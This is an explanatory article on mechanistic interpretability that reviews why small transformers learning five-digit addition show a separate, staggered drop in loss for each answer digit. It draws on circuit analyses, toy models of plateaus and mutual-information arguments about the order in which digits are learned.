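# Why transformers learning five-digit addition show a separate phase change for each digit

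## What was observed, and the two questions it raised

A small transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, learns the six digits of the answer at different times when it is trained to add two five-digit numbers. Its guesses at a given digit hardly improve for a while, then become much better within a short stretch of training. Neel Nanda, a researcher in mechanistic interpretability (working out which algorithms a trained network has learned), reported this pattern in 2022, in a project he had begun with Tom Lieberum. He had a conjecture about why the improvements are sudden. His list of open problems included why each digit improves separately and why the digits improve in the order they do.

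### The task, the model and the loss

One of Nanda's sums is 13452 + 58321 = 071773. It is 18 tokens long, with one token for each digit and one each for the plus and equals signs. The answer always has six digits, with a zero in front when the sum is below 100,000. The model writes the answer from the leading digit to the units digit, which is called plain output; reverse output would start from the units digit. Nanda numbers the answer tokens from 0, the leading digit, to 5, the units digit. Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition In Transformers*, number them from A5, the leading digit, down to A0, the units digit. The leading digit can only be 0 or 1, because two five-digit numbers add up to less than 200,000.

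Nanda's model has a single layer. It turns each token into a list of 128 numbers. Four attention heads then move information from earlier positions in the string to later ones, which is the only way the model can combine digits from the two numbers. A block of 512 simple units (the multilayer perceptron, or MLP) processes the result at each position separately, and the model outputs a probability for every possible next token. These sizes come from the main experiment in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023), which used a model that adds numbers modulo 113.

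Training lowers the cross-entropy loss. For one token this is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the correct token. Per-digit loss is the same quantity for one answer position, averaged over many sums:

*L*ᵢ = −average of ln *p*(*a*ᵢ | the question and the answer digits before *a*ᵢ)

The overall loss is the average of the six per-digit losses. A model that spreads its probability evenly over ten digits has a per-digit loss of ln 10, about 2.3. On the leading digit, which is always 0 or 1, a model that splits its probability evenly between those two has a loss of ln 2, about 0.7. As is usual in training such models, the input contains the correct earlier answer digits rather than the model's own predictions, so a mistake on one digit does not affect the input for the next. Errors spreading from digit to digit therefore cannot explain the staggered curves.

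Nanda uses "phase change" to mean a loss curve shaped like a reversed S, which plateaus or falls slowly, then falls rapidly, then levels off. An ordinary learning curve falls fastest at the start and gradually slows down.

### Six drops

When Nanda and colleagues trained the model on five-digit sums, the overall loss fell with several small bumps. This loss is an average over the six answer tokens, and the bumps appear because the loss on each token has its own drop. The loss on the leading digit starts to fall around step 150, and the loss on the next digit around step 270. The second drop is not visible in the overall curve because it overlaps with the tail of the first.

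The number of phase changes matches the number of digits in the answer. Nanda saw sixteen phase changes when adding fifteen-digit numbers, whose sums have sixteen digits. Quirke and Barez later trained a one-layer model on five-digit addition and also got a distinct curve for each digit. The model learned the leading digit much more quickly than the others.

These phase changes are not grokking, though Nanda came across them while studying it and the two are easy to confuse. A model groks when it first memorises its training data and only much later, often abruptly, starts to get unseen cases right. In between, its training loss is low while its test loss is still high. In the addition experiment, Nanda and colleagues drew new random numbers at every step. With about 10¹⁰ possible pairs, the model almost never saw the same pair twice, so training loss and test loss coincided throughout. Every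 drop in loss was therefore an improvement on sums the model had not seen.

Grokking does appear if the model sees the same 700 sums over and over. Nanda found that number by trial. With far fewer examples the model memorises and stays there, with far more it generalises straight away, and close to the crossover it does one and then the other, provided that training also includes weight decay, a steady pull of the model's weights towards zero. He concluded that the phase change is the more basic phenomenon, and that scarce data and weight decay turn it into grokking. For the addition puzzle this matters mainly because it removes an option. Whatever holds a digit back on its plateau, it cannot be a stock of memorised answers that the model first has to get rid of, since with fresh data there is no such stock worth building. (Nanda and colleagues plot the 700-example run for the answer as a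 whole, so it gives no information about the timing of single digits under grokking.)

### Whether the drops are an artefact of measurement

Some sudden improvements in neural networks disappear when measured differently. Schaeffer and colleagues made this argument in 2023 about "emergent" abilities, which seem to appear suddenly as models grow. Addition shows how this can happen. Suppose a model gets each of the six answer digits right with probability *q*, independently of the others, and is scored by whether all six are right. Its expected score is *q*⁶, which is under 2 per cent at *q* = 0.5 and 53 per cent at *q* = 0.9. A slow, even rise in *q* would therefore look like a sudden jump in the score.

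That objection does not apply to Nanda's curves, which plot cross-entropy, a continuous quantity, for one digit at a time. Similar transitions also appear outside his experiments. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) accept that the choice of metric explains some reported cases of emergence, but they point to sharp transitions in continuous metrics and in the losses on single examples. The bumps also come at different times for different digits, which is some evidence against a cause that affects the whole model at once, such as a change in the learning rate. We would expect such a cause to move all six digits together.

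The term "phase change" is loosely defined here. Nanda preferred an "I know it when I see it" standard to a formal definition, and said that in practice he was happy to include "any striking non-convexities", meaning any place where a curve that should be flattening out speeds up again. He set no threshold for steepness, and he has also warned that a logarithmic time axis makes changes look sharper than they are. "Six phase changes" is therefore a description of six curves by eye. It seems fair, but with this standard it would be hard to say whether a seventh, shallower bend in one of the curves should count.

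A sudden drop in loss can also come from gradual changes inside the model. Barez and colleagues cite controlled experiments in which many attention heads slowly took on the same function, and only their combined effect produced a sharp transition. In the modular-addition model of Nanda and colleagues, the part of the network that generalises grows gradually, well before the test loss falls. A sudden drop in loss on the ten-thousands digit therefore shows that the model became good at that digit quickly, but its weights may have changed more slowly.

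### Smooth curves as sums of small drops

Nanda compared addition with a simpler task. A one-layer model without an MLP sees a string of numbers between 0 and 19, exactly one of which is 10 or higher, and has to repeat that number at the end. The model can solve this with ten separate rules, called skip trigrams, of the form "if 14 occurred earlier and the string is over, output 14". Each rule has its own phase change, but all ten happen at nearly the same time, so the overall loss looks like one clean drop. Nanda's explanation was that the ten rules are equally complex, while some digits of a sum are much harder to learn than others.

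The first half of that explanation is convincing, since the ten rules are interchangeable by design. The second half explains why the digits should separate at all, but it is less convincing because "harder" needs a meaning other than "learned later", and Nanda guessed wrong about which digit should be easiest.

From such cases he drew a broader conjecture, which he labelled as speculation. A network's abilities rest on circuits, sets of components that together carry out one identifiable computation. If every circuit forms in a phase change, because its parts are of little use until the others are in place, then the smooth loss curve of a large model would be the sum of very many small drops at different times. The hidden drop at step 270 shows on a small scale that a sum can conceal a drop, but it does not show that smooth curves in general consist of drops.

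Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, tested the idea on addition again, this time with three-digit numbers, four answer digits, and a three-layer model with about 9 million parameters. They recorded the loss on each of 5,000 answer tokens throughout training and used a clustering algorithm to group tokens whose losses changed in similar ways. The algorithm was given no information about digit positions, but its groups largely matched them. This supports Nanda's method of splitting the loss by digit, because it means that the answer digit is not merely a convenient unit that the experimenter imposed.

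It is apparently not the smallest unit, however. The same clustering failed to separate tokens that need a carry from tokens that do not. In the best cluster 51 per cent of the tokens involved a carry, which is close to what chance would give, since a column that can receive a carry does so about half the time. Kangaslahti and colleagues then split each token's loss further, by the direction in which the model's weights were moving. To a first approximation, the change in the loss on an example *x* during a training step is a sum over directions *b*:

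Δ*L*(*x*) ≈ Σ_b ⟨*b*, ∇*L*(*x*)⟩ ⟨*b*, Δ*θ*⟩

Here ∇*L*(*x*) is the gradient of the loss on *x*, Δ*θ* is the weights' step, and each term is the share of the change due to movement along *b*. The method also adds a small second-order correction. It uses the directions along which the loss surface curves most sharply, adding a new one every 200 steps. Clustering on these partial losses produced a group in which 97 per cent of the tokens involved a carry. Of all the clusters, 36 per cent had their main burst of progress after step 1,000, when the ordinary loss had already gone flat. Clustering on the ordinary loss found no clusters with such late bursts.

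The carry result looks solid. Even random directions gave a cluster with 90 per cent carries, though it missed more of the carry tokens. The figure for late bursts seems less reliable, because it falls from 36 to 3 per cent with random directions and so depends heavily on how the loss is decomposed. The test also uses the moment of greatest acceleration in a curve without requiring that the acceleration be large. For five-digit addition, a single digit's curve can probably contain more than one skill, even where only one drop is visible.

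### The order of the drops

Nanda reported that the order of the phase changes varies between runs, but that the leading digit and the one after it tend to come first. This was an informal remark, not a tally over many runs.

He called it "weird", which makes sense given how much arithmetic each digit needs. In 13452 + 58321, the units digit is 2 + 1. Nothing can carry into that column, so the model only has to add two digits and drop any ten. The ten-thousands digit is 1 + 5 plus a carry from the thousands column, where 3 + 8 makes 11, and the model has to write the resulting 7 before any digit to its right. The leading digit can depend on every column. In 99999 + 00001, it is 1 only because a carry passes through all five columns. If the model first learned the digits that need the least arithmetic, it would start with the units digit and learn the leading digit near the end.

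Nanda's list of open problems contains both puzzles. *Analysing Training Dynamics*, an online table of the problems, gives number 5.1 as "Understanding why 5 digit addition has a phase change per digit (so 6 total?!)" and number 5.2 as "Why do 5-digit addition phase changes happen in that order?" The table lists both under grokking, although they do not strictly belong there.

Problem 5.1 contains two questions that may have different answers. The first is why the loss on a digit falls suddenly rather than gradually. The second is why there are six separate falls, even though all six digits share the same attention heads and MLP, and five of them each need much the same operation, adding the two digits in its column. A model that learned this operation once and applied it to every column would presumably improve on all five digits together. The order assumed in Problem 5.2 is only partly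 consistent, so an answer has to explain why the leading digits usually improve first and also allow for the order of the remaining digits to vary between runs. Nanda and Lieberum, as Quirke and Barez point out, had not identified the circuits behind the curves, so it was unclear whether the six digits required one computation or several.

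## What trained addition models compute for each digit

*Towards Interpretability of 5 digit addition* (Quirke, 2023), an early proposal from a hackathon about the circuits behind Nanda's curves, splits column addition into three skills. Base addition adds a column's two digits modulo 10, ignoring any carry, so 7 + 9 gives 6. A local carry is the carry a column produces from its own digits, regardless of any carry from the right. The third skill is recognising a column whose digits sum to nine, which produces no carry of its own but passes on any carry it receives. A carry that travels through one or more such columns, as in 445 + 555 = 1000, is called a carry cascade.

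Let *D*ᵢ and *D*′ᵢ be the two digits in column *i*, with the units column as column 0, and let *c*ᵢ be the carry that leaves the column. Then the rules for the answer digit *A*ᵢ are:

*A*ᵢ = (*D*ᵢ + *D*′ᵢ + *c*ᵢ₋₁) mod 10

*c*ᵢ = 1 if *D*ᵢ + *D*′ᵢ ≥ 10, or if *D*ᵢ + *D*′ᵢ = 9 and *c*ᵢ₋₁ = 1; otherwise *c*ᵢ = 0

No carry enters the units column, and the leading digit *A*₅ is simply *c*₄.

Quirke expected the model to learn these skills in an order set by their dependencies. Recognising a local carry does not lower the loss until the model also adds that carry to the next column. He therefore expected the model to learn base addition first, since that alone gets most digits right about half the time. It would then learn to use carries, one column at a time from the right, and would learn cascades last because few sums need them. He described several experiments but ran none. One was to give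 the model sums such as 33333 + 88888, where every column carries, then silence the neurons that respond most strongly and check whether the carries disappear.

Quirke's explanation of the order in which digits are learned rests on a misreading. He took Nanda's token 0 for the units digit, which needs only base addition, and so found it natural that tokens 0 and 1 tend to be learned first. But Nanda states in a footnote that token 0 is the leading digit, to which base addition does not apply. That digit is at the end of the chain of carries, so Quirke's reasoning predicts that it is learned last. For fifteen-digit numbers, Quirke expected sixteen drops in loss, one for base addition in all columns at once and fifteen for carries. Nanda also counted sixteen, but his were one per digit, while Quirke's account implies two for most digits.

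### One digit from three columns

Quirke and Barez kept the three skills and looked for them in a model with one layer and three attention heads, trained on 1.8 million of the 10 billion possible sums (an appendix says about 1.5 million). Every training step used new sums, as in Nanda's experiment, but Quirke and Barez made carry cascades more common than they would be by chance. Models with two or four heads also learned the task, but the model with three was the easiest to interpret. With four heads, the number in Nanda's model, two heads attended to the same digits and seemed to split one job.

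The model's useful computation starts at the equals sign. From there, each attention head attends to the digit columns from left to right, moving one column per answer token, and the three heads stay one column apart. In a grid plot, their attention forms two staircases, one for each number being added. At each step, the model therefore has information from three neighbouring columns.

Quirke and Barez worked out the procedure for the thousands digit, and the hundreds digit uses the same one. The sum 54321 + 77779 = 132100 needs every part of it at the hundreds digit:

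1. One head attends to the hundreds column, 3 and 7. Base addition gives 0.
2. Another head attends to the tens column, 2 and 7. These sum to nine, so the column has no local carry but will pass one on.
3. The remaining head attends to the units column, 1 and 9, which produces a local carry.
4. The MLP combines the three results. The carry from the units passes through the tens, and the hundreds digit becomes 0 + 1 = 1.

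The tens and units digits need only part of this, because they have fewer columns to their right.

The evidence for this division of labour comes from ablation experiments in which Quirke and Barez replaced one head's output at a time with its average over many sums. On sums without carries, the loss rose from 0.05 to 3.7 when they replaced the base-addition head, but only to 0.08 when they replaced either of the other heads. A loss of 3.7 is well above what guessing evenly among the digits would give, so the damaged model was confidently wrong. An appendix gives somewhat different figures with the same pattern.

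Quirke and Barez also ablated all the heads at one position at a time, and the errors fell mainly on one answer digit. When they did this at the position that produces the ten-thousands digit, 97 answers had only that digit wrong, while the next most common error pattern occurred seven times. They take this as evidence that each step computes one digit, which fits their view that the model runs a parallel stream for each digit. The test is weaker than it looks, because in a one-layer model the heads at one position can only affect the token predicted there. The model's design puts the streams at separate positions, and they all use the same weights.

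The heads must attend to different columns for each digit. A model that attends to the right columns for the thousands digit does not automatically attend to the right ones for the tens digit, even if the MLP could treat both in the same way. This may be part of why digits can improve separately despite sharing their weights, but Quirke and Barez did not test it.

The last step of the procedure is the least certain. Quirke and Barez propose that the MLP stores a table of 60 entries for each digit. The farthest column has two possible results (carry or no carry), the neighbouring column three (carry, nine or neither) and the digit's own column ten, and 2 × 3 × 10 = 60. They say they have not proved this by experiment. Kruthoff (2024), *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers*, gives some reason for doubt. In his one-layer models, a staircase pattern adds the vectors that stand for the two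 digits, so 2 + 1 and 3 + 0 give different results, and the rest of the model has to correct for the difference. If the same is true of Quirke and Barez's model, the MLP receives more than ten distinct inputs for the digit's own column and has to do part of the base addition itself.

Nanda remarked early on that the five-digit model used a variant of the trigonometric algorithm he had found for modular addition. In that algorithm, the network represents numbers as angles on a circle and adds them by rotation. This would suit base addition, which is addition modulo 10. Quirke and Barez mention the modular-addition result but don't report looking for rotations in their own model. Kruthoff describes a pentagonal arrangement of the input digits in his models, which may hint at a circular code. Nobody seems to have tested Nanda's remark directly in five-digit addition.

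### Carry cascades and the second layer

The three-column procedure cannot handle a carry from further away. In 00445 + 00555, the thousands digit should be 1, because a carry from the units passes through both the tens and the hundreds. The heads for that digit reach only as far as the tens column, which sums to nine and produces no carry on its own, so the procedure gives 0. Quirke and Barez found that their model had low loss on sums such as 45 + 55, where the carry passes through one column, but high loss on sums such as 445 + 555. A second model, with a different random seed, optimiser and answer format, had the same weakness.

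The three-column procedure should get about 1.35 per cent of random sums wrong. A digit goes wrong when the two columns to its right both sum to nine, which happens in one sum in a hundred, and a carry arrives from further right, which happens a little under half the time. Three of the six answer digits have enough columns to their right for this, and the estimate allows for overlaps between them. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, counted 12,621 errors per million, or 1.26 per cent, in a one-layer model that reproduced the earlier result. If the test sums were random, this is close to the expected rate.

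Training the one-layer model on more cascades made it learn faster but did not lower its final loss. Using four or five heads did not help either. Adding a second layer helped, and a five-digit model with two layers and three heads per layer made no errors in a million sums. In the latest version of the study, Quirke and colleagues trained 46 models on addition, subtraction or both, and 29 of them exceeded 99.99 per cent accuracy, on numbers of up to 13 digits.

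The accurate addition models sort each column into one of three states: a definite carry (the digits sum to ten or more), a possible carry (exactly nine) or no carry (eight or less). They then resolve each possible carry by giving it the final state of the column to its right. In 44444 + 55556, the units column is a definite carry and the four higher columns are possible carries, so the carry passes through all four and makes the leading digit 1. In the models that also subtract, many of the heads that handle carries handle borrowing too. Quirke and colleagues confirmed the carry circuit in four models by swapping activations between sums and checking that the answers changed as the algorithm predicts.

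The two-layer models share more computation across digits. They do some of the carry computation before the equals sign, where a single head can affect three or more answer digits. A model that learned such a shared part all at once should improve on several digits together. Quirke and colleagues did not study when each digit is learned, so whether this happens is unknown. At the step that produces the hundreds digit, a five-digit model computes a rough carry from the neighbouring column and switches to a more accurate value from an earlier step only where the two disagree. Quirke and colleagues suggest that the model learned a rough carry early and refined it later. This is plausible given the finished circuit, but they did not check it against earlier stages of training.

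### The skills during training

Quirke and Barez tracked the separate skills through training in their one-layer model by splitting the loss on each digit according to what the sum requires. For the tens, hundreds and thousands digits, sums with and without a carry start at the same high loss. Both losses then fall quickly, with the loss on carry sums lagging behind, before improving slowly. Quirke and Barez expected this lag because adding a carry correctly requires a correct base sum. The lag also means that the drop in one digit's loss is two drops close together, which fits Kangaslahti and colleagues' finding that a digit's loss curve can fail to show when the model learns carries.

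They tentatively call the three stretches memorisation, algorithm discovery and cleanup. "Memorisation" is a doubtful name, because the model receives new sums at every step. Their description of the digits as learned "semi-independently" is more careful, but it is based on the shape of the curves. They did not test whether delaying the learning of one digit would delay another. The algorithm they found gives no reason to expect that it would. The model computes the carries for each answer digit directly from the question, without using the other answer digits, so it does not need the right-to-left order that Quirke had predicted.

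The loss on the ten-thousands digit started lower than the loss on the three digits to its right and stayed lower, for sums with and without carries. The same happened with other random seeds and with ten-digit and fifteen-digit numbers. Together with the fast leading digit, this agrees with the order that Nanda reported. Quirke and Barez attribute part of the gap to carry cascades not occurring at this digit, although 09999 + 00001 produces one there. They also noticed that the model uses all three heads at the equals sign, which is more than the three-column procedure needs there. They assume that this extra computation allows a faster-learning algorithm for the first two answer digits, but they had not worked out what the algorithm is.

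The losses at the end of training follow a similar order. They were below 0.001 on the leading and ten-thousands digits, 0.003 on the thousands digit, 0.008 on the hundreds digit, 0.046 on the tens digit and 0.001 on the units digit. These figures may be noisy, since a training batch contained only 64 sums. But the tens digit had the highest loss even though it can only receive a carry directly from the units column, so cascading carries cannot explain that loss.

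None of this links a drop in loss to a change in a particular part of the network. Kruthoff came closer, in one-layer models with two heads that added three-digit numbers. The loss dropped suddenly when the attention pattern turned into a staircase, which could happen in one head before the other. Kruthoff attributes the drop to the change in attention, which makes sense because a model cannot add two digits until it brings them together. His models predicted the whole answer at once, at three equals signs, so they used neither plain nor reverse output. They also saw the same training sums many times, though he reports that the change was not grokking.

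Kruthoff did not divide the loss by digit, however, so his result explains why the improvement is sudden but not why it is staggered. The two-layer models in the same study formed the staircase quickly and showed no interesting changes later in training, but they support the distinction between adding and carrying. When Kruthoff removed the last MLP, the models still got at least 90 per cent of digits right in sums without carries. Where a digit needed a carry, they got at most 14 per cent right, and nearly all the wrong digits were exactly one too low.

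In *200 COP in MI: Analysing Training Dynamics*, the post that presents the open problems, Nanda advised researchers to understand the final model first and then use that knowledge to study training. He and his colleagues had done this for modular addition, using the finished algorithm to design measurements to take throughout training. For five-digit addition, these studies describe much of the finished algorithm but do not include such measurements. Researchers could fill this gap by saving a model many times during training, recording when the heads for each answer digit begin to attend to the right columns, and comparing those times with the drops in loss across several random seeds. The finished circuit alone is not enough, because the same circuit could result whichever digit the model learned first.

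## Why each drop should be sudden, and why the leading digit should come first

To explain the drops, we need to know how the model learns the circuit as well as how the finished circuit works. Nanda proposed an explanation for why the drops are sudden. Gradient descent changes each weight according to how much a small change in it would lower the loss. If two parts of a circuit help only in combination, and neither exists yet, improving one barely lowers the loss, so its gradient is close to zero. Once rough versions of both exist, improving one makes the other more useful. The gradients then grow together, and the loss falls faster and faster until the circuit is nearly complete.

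Nanda's main example was the induction circuit, which continues repeated text. One attention head records which token came before each token. A second head uses those records to find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts whatever followed it. Nanda considered how such a circuit could start to form. In one of his tasks, which used random tokens, the model learned even though the first head alone could never lower the loss. This counts against the idea that one part forms because it is useful alone and the other builds on it later. He also thought it unlikely that the weights would reach a working circuit by chance. He preferred the explanation that a randomly initialised network already contains weak versions of many circuits, and that training strengthens the useful ones. For instance, a head that attends evenly to all earlier tokens picks up a little information about the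 previous one. He labelled all of this speculation.

The argument suits column addition well. In 13452 + 58321, the thousands column contains 3 and 8. If a head brings only the 3 to the position where the model predicts the thousands digit, the other digit is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9, and so is the answer, so the 3 alone doesn't help the model predict it. The model has to bring both digits together, and the MLP has to turn the pair into a sum, before the loss on that digit can fall much.

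### A toy model of the S-shaped curve

Adam Jermyn and Buck Shlegeris, two AI safety researchers, put the idea into equations in 2022. They began with a case that has no plateau. If a model has to learn one number *a*, and its loss is ½(*a* − *ã*)², the gap between its estimate *ã* and the target shrinks exponentially, fastest at the start. They then made the target a product of two vectors, *a* and *b*, which the model has to match with two vectors of its own, *ã* and *b̃*:

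*L* = ½ Σᵢⱼ (*a*ᵢ*b*ⱼ − *ã*ᵢ*b̃*ⱼ)²

Under gradient descent with very small steps, the model's vectors change as follows:

d*ã*/d*t* = *a*(*b*·*b̃*) − *ã*|*b̃*|²

d*b̃*/d*t* = *b*(*a*·*ã*) − *b̃*|*ã*|²

The first term in each equation pulls a vector towards its target, with a strength that depends on how well the *other* vector already matches. Random vectors with many dimensions are nearly perpendicular to any given target, so this pull is tiny at first. The second term shrinks the vectors. The loss therefore dips a little as the wrong parts of the initial vectors shrink, then stays flat while the correct parts slowly strengthen each other. It falls quickly once the correct parts are large enough, and levels off as they approach the target.

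A simplified version can be solved exactly. Let *a* and *b* have length 1, multiply the target by a strength *s*, and suppose that the wrong parts have gone and the two correct parts are equal. Their product *u*, which has to grow from a small starting value *u*₀ to *s*, then obeys

d*u*/d*t* = 2*u*(*s* − *u*), so that *u*(*t*) = *s* / (1 + (*s*/*u*₀ − 1)*e*^(−2*st*))

This is an S-shaped curve. If *u* starts at a millionth of *s*, reaching a tenth of its final value takes about 2.6 times as long as climbing from there to nine tenths. The time to reach half its final value is ln(*s*/*u*₀ − 1)/(2*s*), so doubling the signal strength roughly halves that time. The loss would therefore drop at different times for skills with different signal strengths, even if they all started together.

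Nam, Fonseca and colleagues solved a related model with many skills in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (2024), and derived formulas for how each skill emerges. Each skill has its own basis function, a fixed function that represents only that skill. This makes the mathematics tractable, but it also assumes that the skills are separate. In five-digit addition, that separateness needs explaining because the digits share weights.

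The toy model's plateau also depends on the set-up. When Jermyn and Shlegeris used 100-dimensional vectors and a target that was a sum of 100 such products, the plateau disappeared because the random start already overlapped with the target. It came back when Jermyn switched to the Adam optimiser, a common choice for training transformers. Nanda thought the toy model explained much of what he had seen in his own experiments. The model makes the composition argument precise, but it doesn't show that the same process happens inside a transformer.

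### What happens during the plateau

*What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (Gopalani and Hu, 2025) looked for it in small transformers trained on several tasks, with new examples at every step. In one task, the model added two numbers of up to four digits and wrote the digits of the answer in reverse order. During the plateau, it already got the leading digit right, although it writes that digit last. It was still forming the attention pattern of the finished model, in which each answer position attends mainly to the digits it needs.

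Gopalani and Hu tested cause and effect on a simpler task. The model receives 16 numbers, copies the first, and then gives the sum of each neighbouring pair modulo 17, which is close to base addition. They measured how much of the model's attention fell on the numbers it needed. This share rose steadily between steps 50 and 150, while the loss hardly moved. Multiplying the attention on the right numbers by ten from the start made the model converge sooner, while multiplying it by 0.2 or 0.5 made the plateau last longer.

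They also gave the model some of its final weights in advance and trained the rest from scratch. The plateau almost disappeared when they supplied the final embeddings and attention weights, but remained when they supplied the final MLP. This supports the idea that one part of the circuit delays the rest, and it agrees with Kruthoff's observation that the loss dropped when the attention pattern turned into a staircase. But it differs from the toy model, where the two parts are interchangeable and supplying either one removes the plateau.

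A possible reason is that attention is a two-part problem in its own right. A head computes its attention scores by multiplying the outputs of two weight matrices, and neither matrix is much use without the other. Gopalani and Hu leave open why attention is slow to learn, though they did rule out two suspects. The plateau also appeared with plain stochastic gradient descent instead of Adam, and it did not depend on the softmax, the function that normally turns attention scores into proportions. (Adding the softmax made the plateau longer.)

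The same task is also evidence about why addition has six drops. Fifteen of the task's 16 outputs need the same operation on different pairs of numbers, so the model has to attend to different positions for each one. But the overall loss has one sharp drop, much as Nanda's ten skip trigrams appeared almost together. Having to find a different column for each digit is apparently not enough to separate the drops. The digits of a sum must also differ in how hard they are to learn, and the obvious difference is the carry.

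### How far each skill lowers the loss

A short calculation gives the loss to expect on each digit at each stage, which none of these studies reports. The table shows the lowest average loss a model can reach as it learns each successive skill, assuming that the two addends are drawn uniformly from 0 to 99,999 and that the model uses only the question, not the earlier answer digits.

| Skills so far | Leading digit | Ten-thousands, thousands, hundreds | Tens | Units |
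|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which digits can occur | 0.69 | 2.30 | 2.30 | 2.30 |
| Plus base addition | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Plus local carry from the column to the right | 0.17 | 0.16–0.17 | 0 | 0 |
| Plus recognising a nine in that column | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0 | 0 |

The first row gives the loss from guessing. On a middle digit, base addition leaves two candidates, such as 7 without a carry and 8 with one. They are about equally likely, so the loss falls to 0.69. If the next column to the right produces a local carry, the candidate with a carry is correct. If it does not, a carry still arrives about one time in eleven, when that column sums to nine and passes on a carry from further right. A model that cannot detect nines must assign some probability to a carry in every sum without a local carry, so its loss stays near 0.17. A model that can detect them is uncertain only in the one sum in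 ten where the next column sums to nine, so its loss is 0.1 × 0.69, or about 0.07.

The loss on a middle digit could therefore drop by about 1.6, pause near 0.69, and then drop by a smaller amount when the model learns to use carries. The pause will be visible only if the model learns carries much later than base addition. The units digit needs no carry, so its loss can fall from 2.30 to 0 in one step.

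Neither Nanda nor Quirke and Barez report a pause at 0.69. Quirke and Barez estimated that base addition is worth 50 per cent and cascades 5 per cent, but these figures look like shares of answers that become correct and do not translate directly into cross-entropy. A model at that pause would have a loss of about 0.69 on sums both with and without a carry, because it could not distinguish them. The lag of the carry sums in their curves and the lack of a reported pause suggest that the second drop begins before the first has finished.

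### What a single input digit reveals

The calculation gives the size of each drop but not its time, so it does not explain why the leading digit tends to come before the units digit. Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026), in *Shattered Compositionality*, propose that what matters early in training is how much the model can gain from simple correlations between the question and the answer. They measure this by mutual information:

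*I*(*X*; *Y*) = Σ *p*(*x*, *y*) ln [*p*(*x*, *y*) / (*p*(*x*)*p*(*y*))]

With natural logarithms, this is the average amount by which knowing *X* lowers the best possible cross-entropy loss on *Y*. It is zero exactly when *X* and *Y* are independent.

Zhao and colleagues proved that, for sums of four random numbers between 0 and 999, the top digit of each addend has positive mutual information with the leading answer digit. No input digit has any mutual information with any other answer digit. But if the carry out of a column is known, the input digits in that column become informative about the answer digit below them.

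The zeros occur because, if one digit in a column is uniformly random, the column's sum modulo 10 is too, whatever the other digits are. Only one random digit is needed, so this also holds for two addends. The 3 in the thousands column of 13452 + 58321 was an example.

The leading digit is different because it depends on the size of the sum. If the top digit of one addend is *k*, the leading answer digit is 1 when the other top digit is at least 10 − *k*, which has probability *k*/10. It is also 1 when the other top digit is 9 − *k* and a carry comes in from the right, which adds about 0.1 × 0.5. The total is 0.05 + 0.1*k*, so the leading digit is 1 in about 5 per cent of sums when *k* is 0 and 95 per cent when *k* is 9. Using this input digit alone lowers the loss from 0.69 to 0.50. The thousands digit of an addend has a much weaker effect, moving the probability only between about 0.455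 and 0.545.

A model can therefore learn the leading digit by small steps. That digit is 1 exactly when a weighted sum of the ten input digits reaches 100,000, so each input digit can push the prediction up or down independently of the rest, and the two top digits have the most influence. This approach fails for the other answer digits. If no single input digit is informative, adding up their separate contributions to the model's output scores can't beat guessing, because the loss is a convex function of those contributions and its slope is zero where they are all zero. This connects the theorem to gradient descent, at least for the simplest route through the network. It also connects the order of the drops to their suddenness, since the loss should plateau for the digits where a partial solution doesn't reduce it.

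### From the leading digit to the next

Carries can make the other digits easier to learn. Suppose one digit in a column is 3 and no carry comes in. If the column produces a carry, the other digit is 7, 8 or 9, so the answer digit is 0, 1 or 2. If it doesn't, the answer digit is between 3 and 9. A model that has the column's outgoing carry can therefore improve its guess using just one of the two digits being added.

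The leading digit is the carry out of the ten-thousands column. In plain output, the model already has this digit as input when it predicts the ten-thousands digit. If the leading digit is 1, the next digit is 0 with probability 0.19 and 9 with probability 0.01. Before it can add, the model could lower its loss on the ten-thousands digit from 2.30 to 2.11 by using the leading digit alone, and to 1.87 by also using one of the top input digits.

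The thousands digit has no such shortcut. The answer's ten-thousands digit includes the carry from the thousands column, but the sum of two random digits hides it, as Zhao and colleagues point out for the lower columns in their own task. The model can recover that carry only once it can do base addition in the ten-thousands column. This fits Nanda's observation that the leading digit and the one after it tend to be learned first. It might also explain why the loss on the ten-thousands digit started lower in Quirke and Barez's model, which they attribute to extra computation at the equals sign. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation.

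Reverse output removes the shortcut for the ten-thousands digit too, because the model writes the leading digit last. Any help from carries must then come from the model's own computation. Zhao and colleagues suggest that learning the leading digit makes the model represent the top carry, which makes the next digit learnable, and so on down to the units. This would be gating, where the model cannot learn one digit until it has learned another.

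On this view, Nanda's puzzle comes from confusing how much arithmetic a digit requires with how much partial information about the inputs helps the model predict it. The units digit requires the least arithmetic, but the model's predictions of it don't improve until the model uses both of its input digits together. The leading digit can depend on all ten input digits, yet rough values for two of them are enough to predict it correctly in most sums.

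This argument is convincing for the leading digit and, in plain output, for the one after it, but much weaker for the rest. The theorem describes the data and proves nothing about what gradient descent does with them. It also considers input digits one at a time, whereas a transformer can learn from pairs. Together, the two units digits give the full 2.30 nats of information about their output digit, while the two digits in a middle column give about 1.61 nats without the carry. If the transformer learns the strongest signal first, as the toy model does, it should learn the units digit before the middle digits. Since single digits and pairs favour different orders, it would not be surprising if the order of the later digits varied between runs, as Nanda found.

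Zhao and colleagues call their account a hypothesis. They support it by reporting that as the error on each digit fell, the mutual information between the input digits and the model's predictions approached its value in the data. But this would happen whatever caused the improvement, because a model that gets a digit right must reproduce the dependencies between the input digits and the correct answers. A better test of gating is to stop a model from learning the leading digit and see whether it can still learn the others.

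## What happens when the training is altered

Zhao and colleagues ran that test on models that add four numbers instead of two, as in 349 + 102 + 382 + 907 = 1740. Each addend is a random number from 0 to 999, so the leading digit of the answer is the thousands digit, which runs from 0 to 3. A column can carry up to 3 into the next, not just 1. The standard model has six layers and 10.6 million parameters. It trained on a million sums in batches of 512, so it repeated the whole set about every 2,000 steps. Nanda's model and Quirke and Barez's model trained on new sums at every step.

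Zhao and colleagues tracked each digit by having the model write out its answers to test sums and counting how often that digit was wrong. Guessing gives an error of 90 per cent on the hundreds, tens and units digits.

### From the leading digit down to the units

The model learned the thousands digit first, then the hundreds, the tens and finally the units. With plain output, it learned the tens digit after about 25,000 steps and the units digit after about 40,000.

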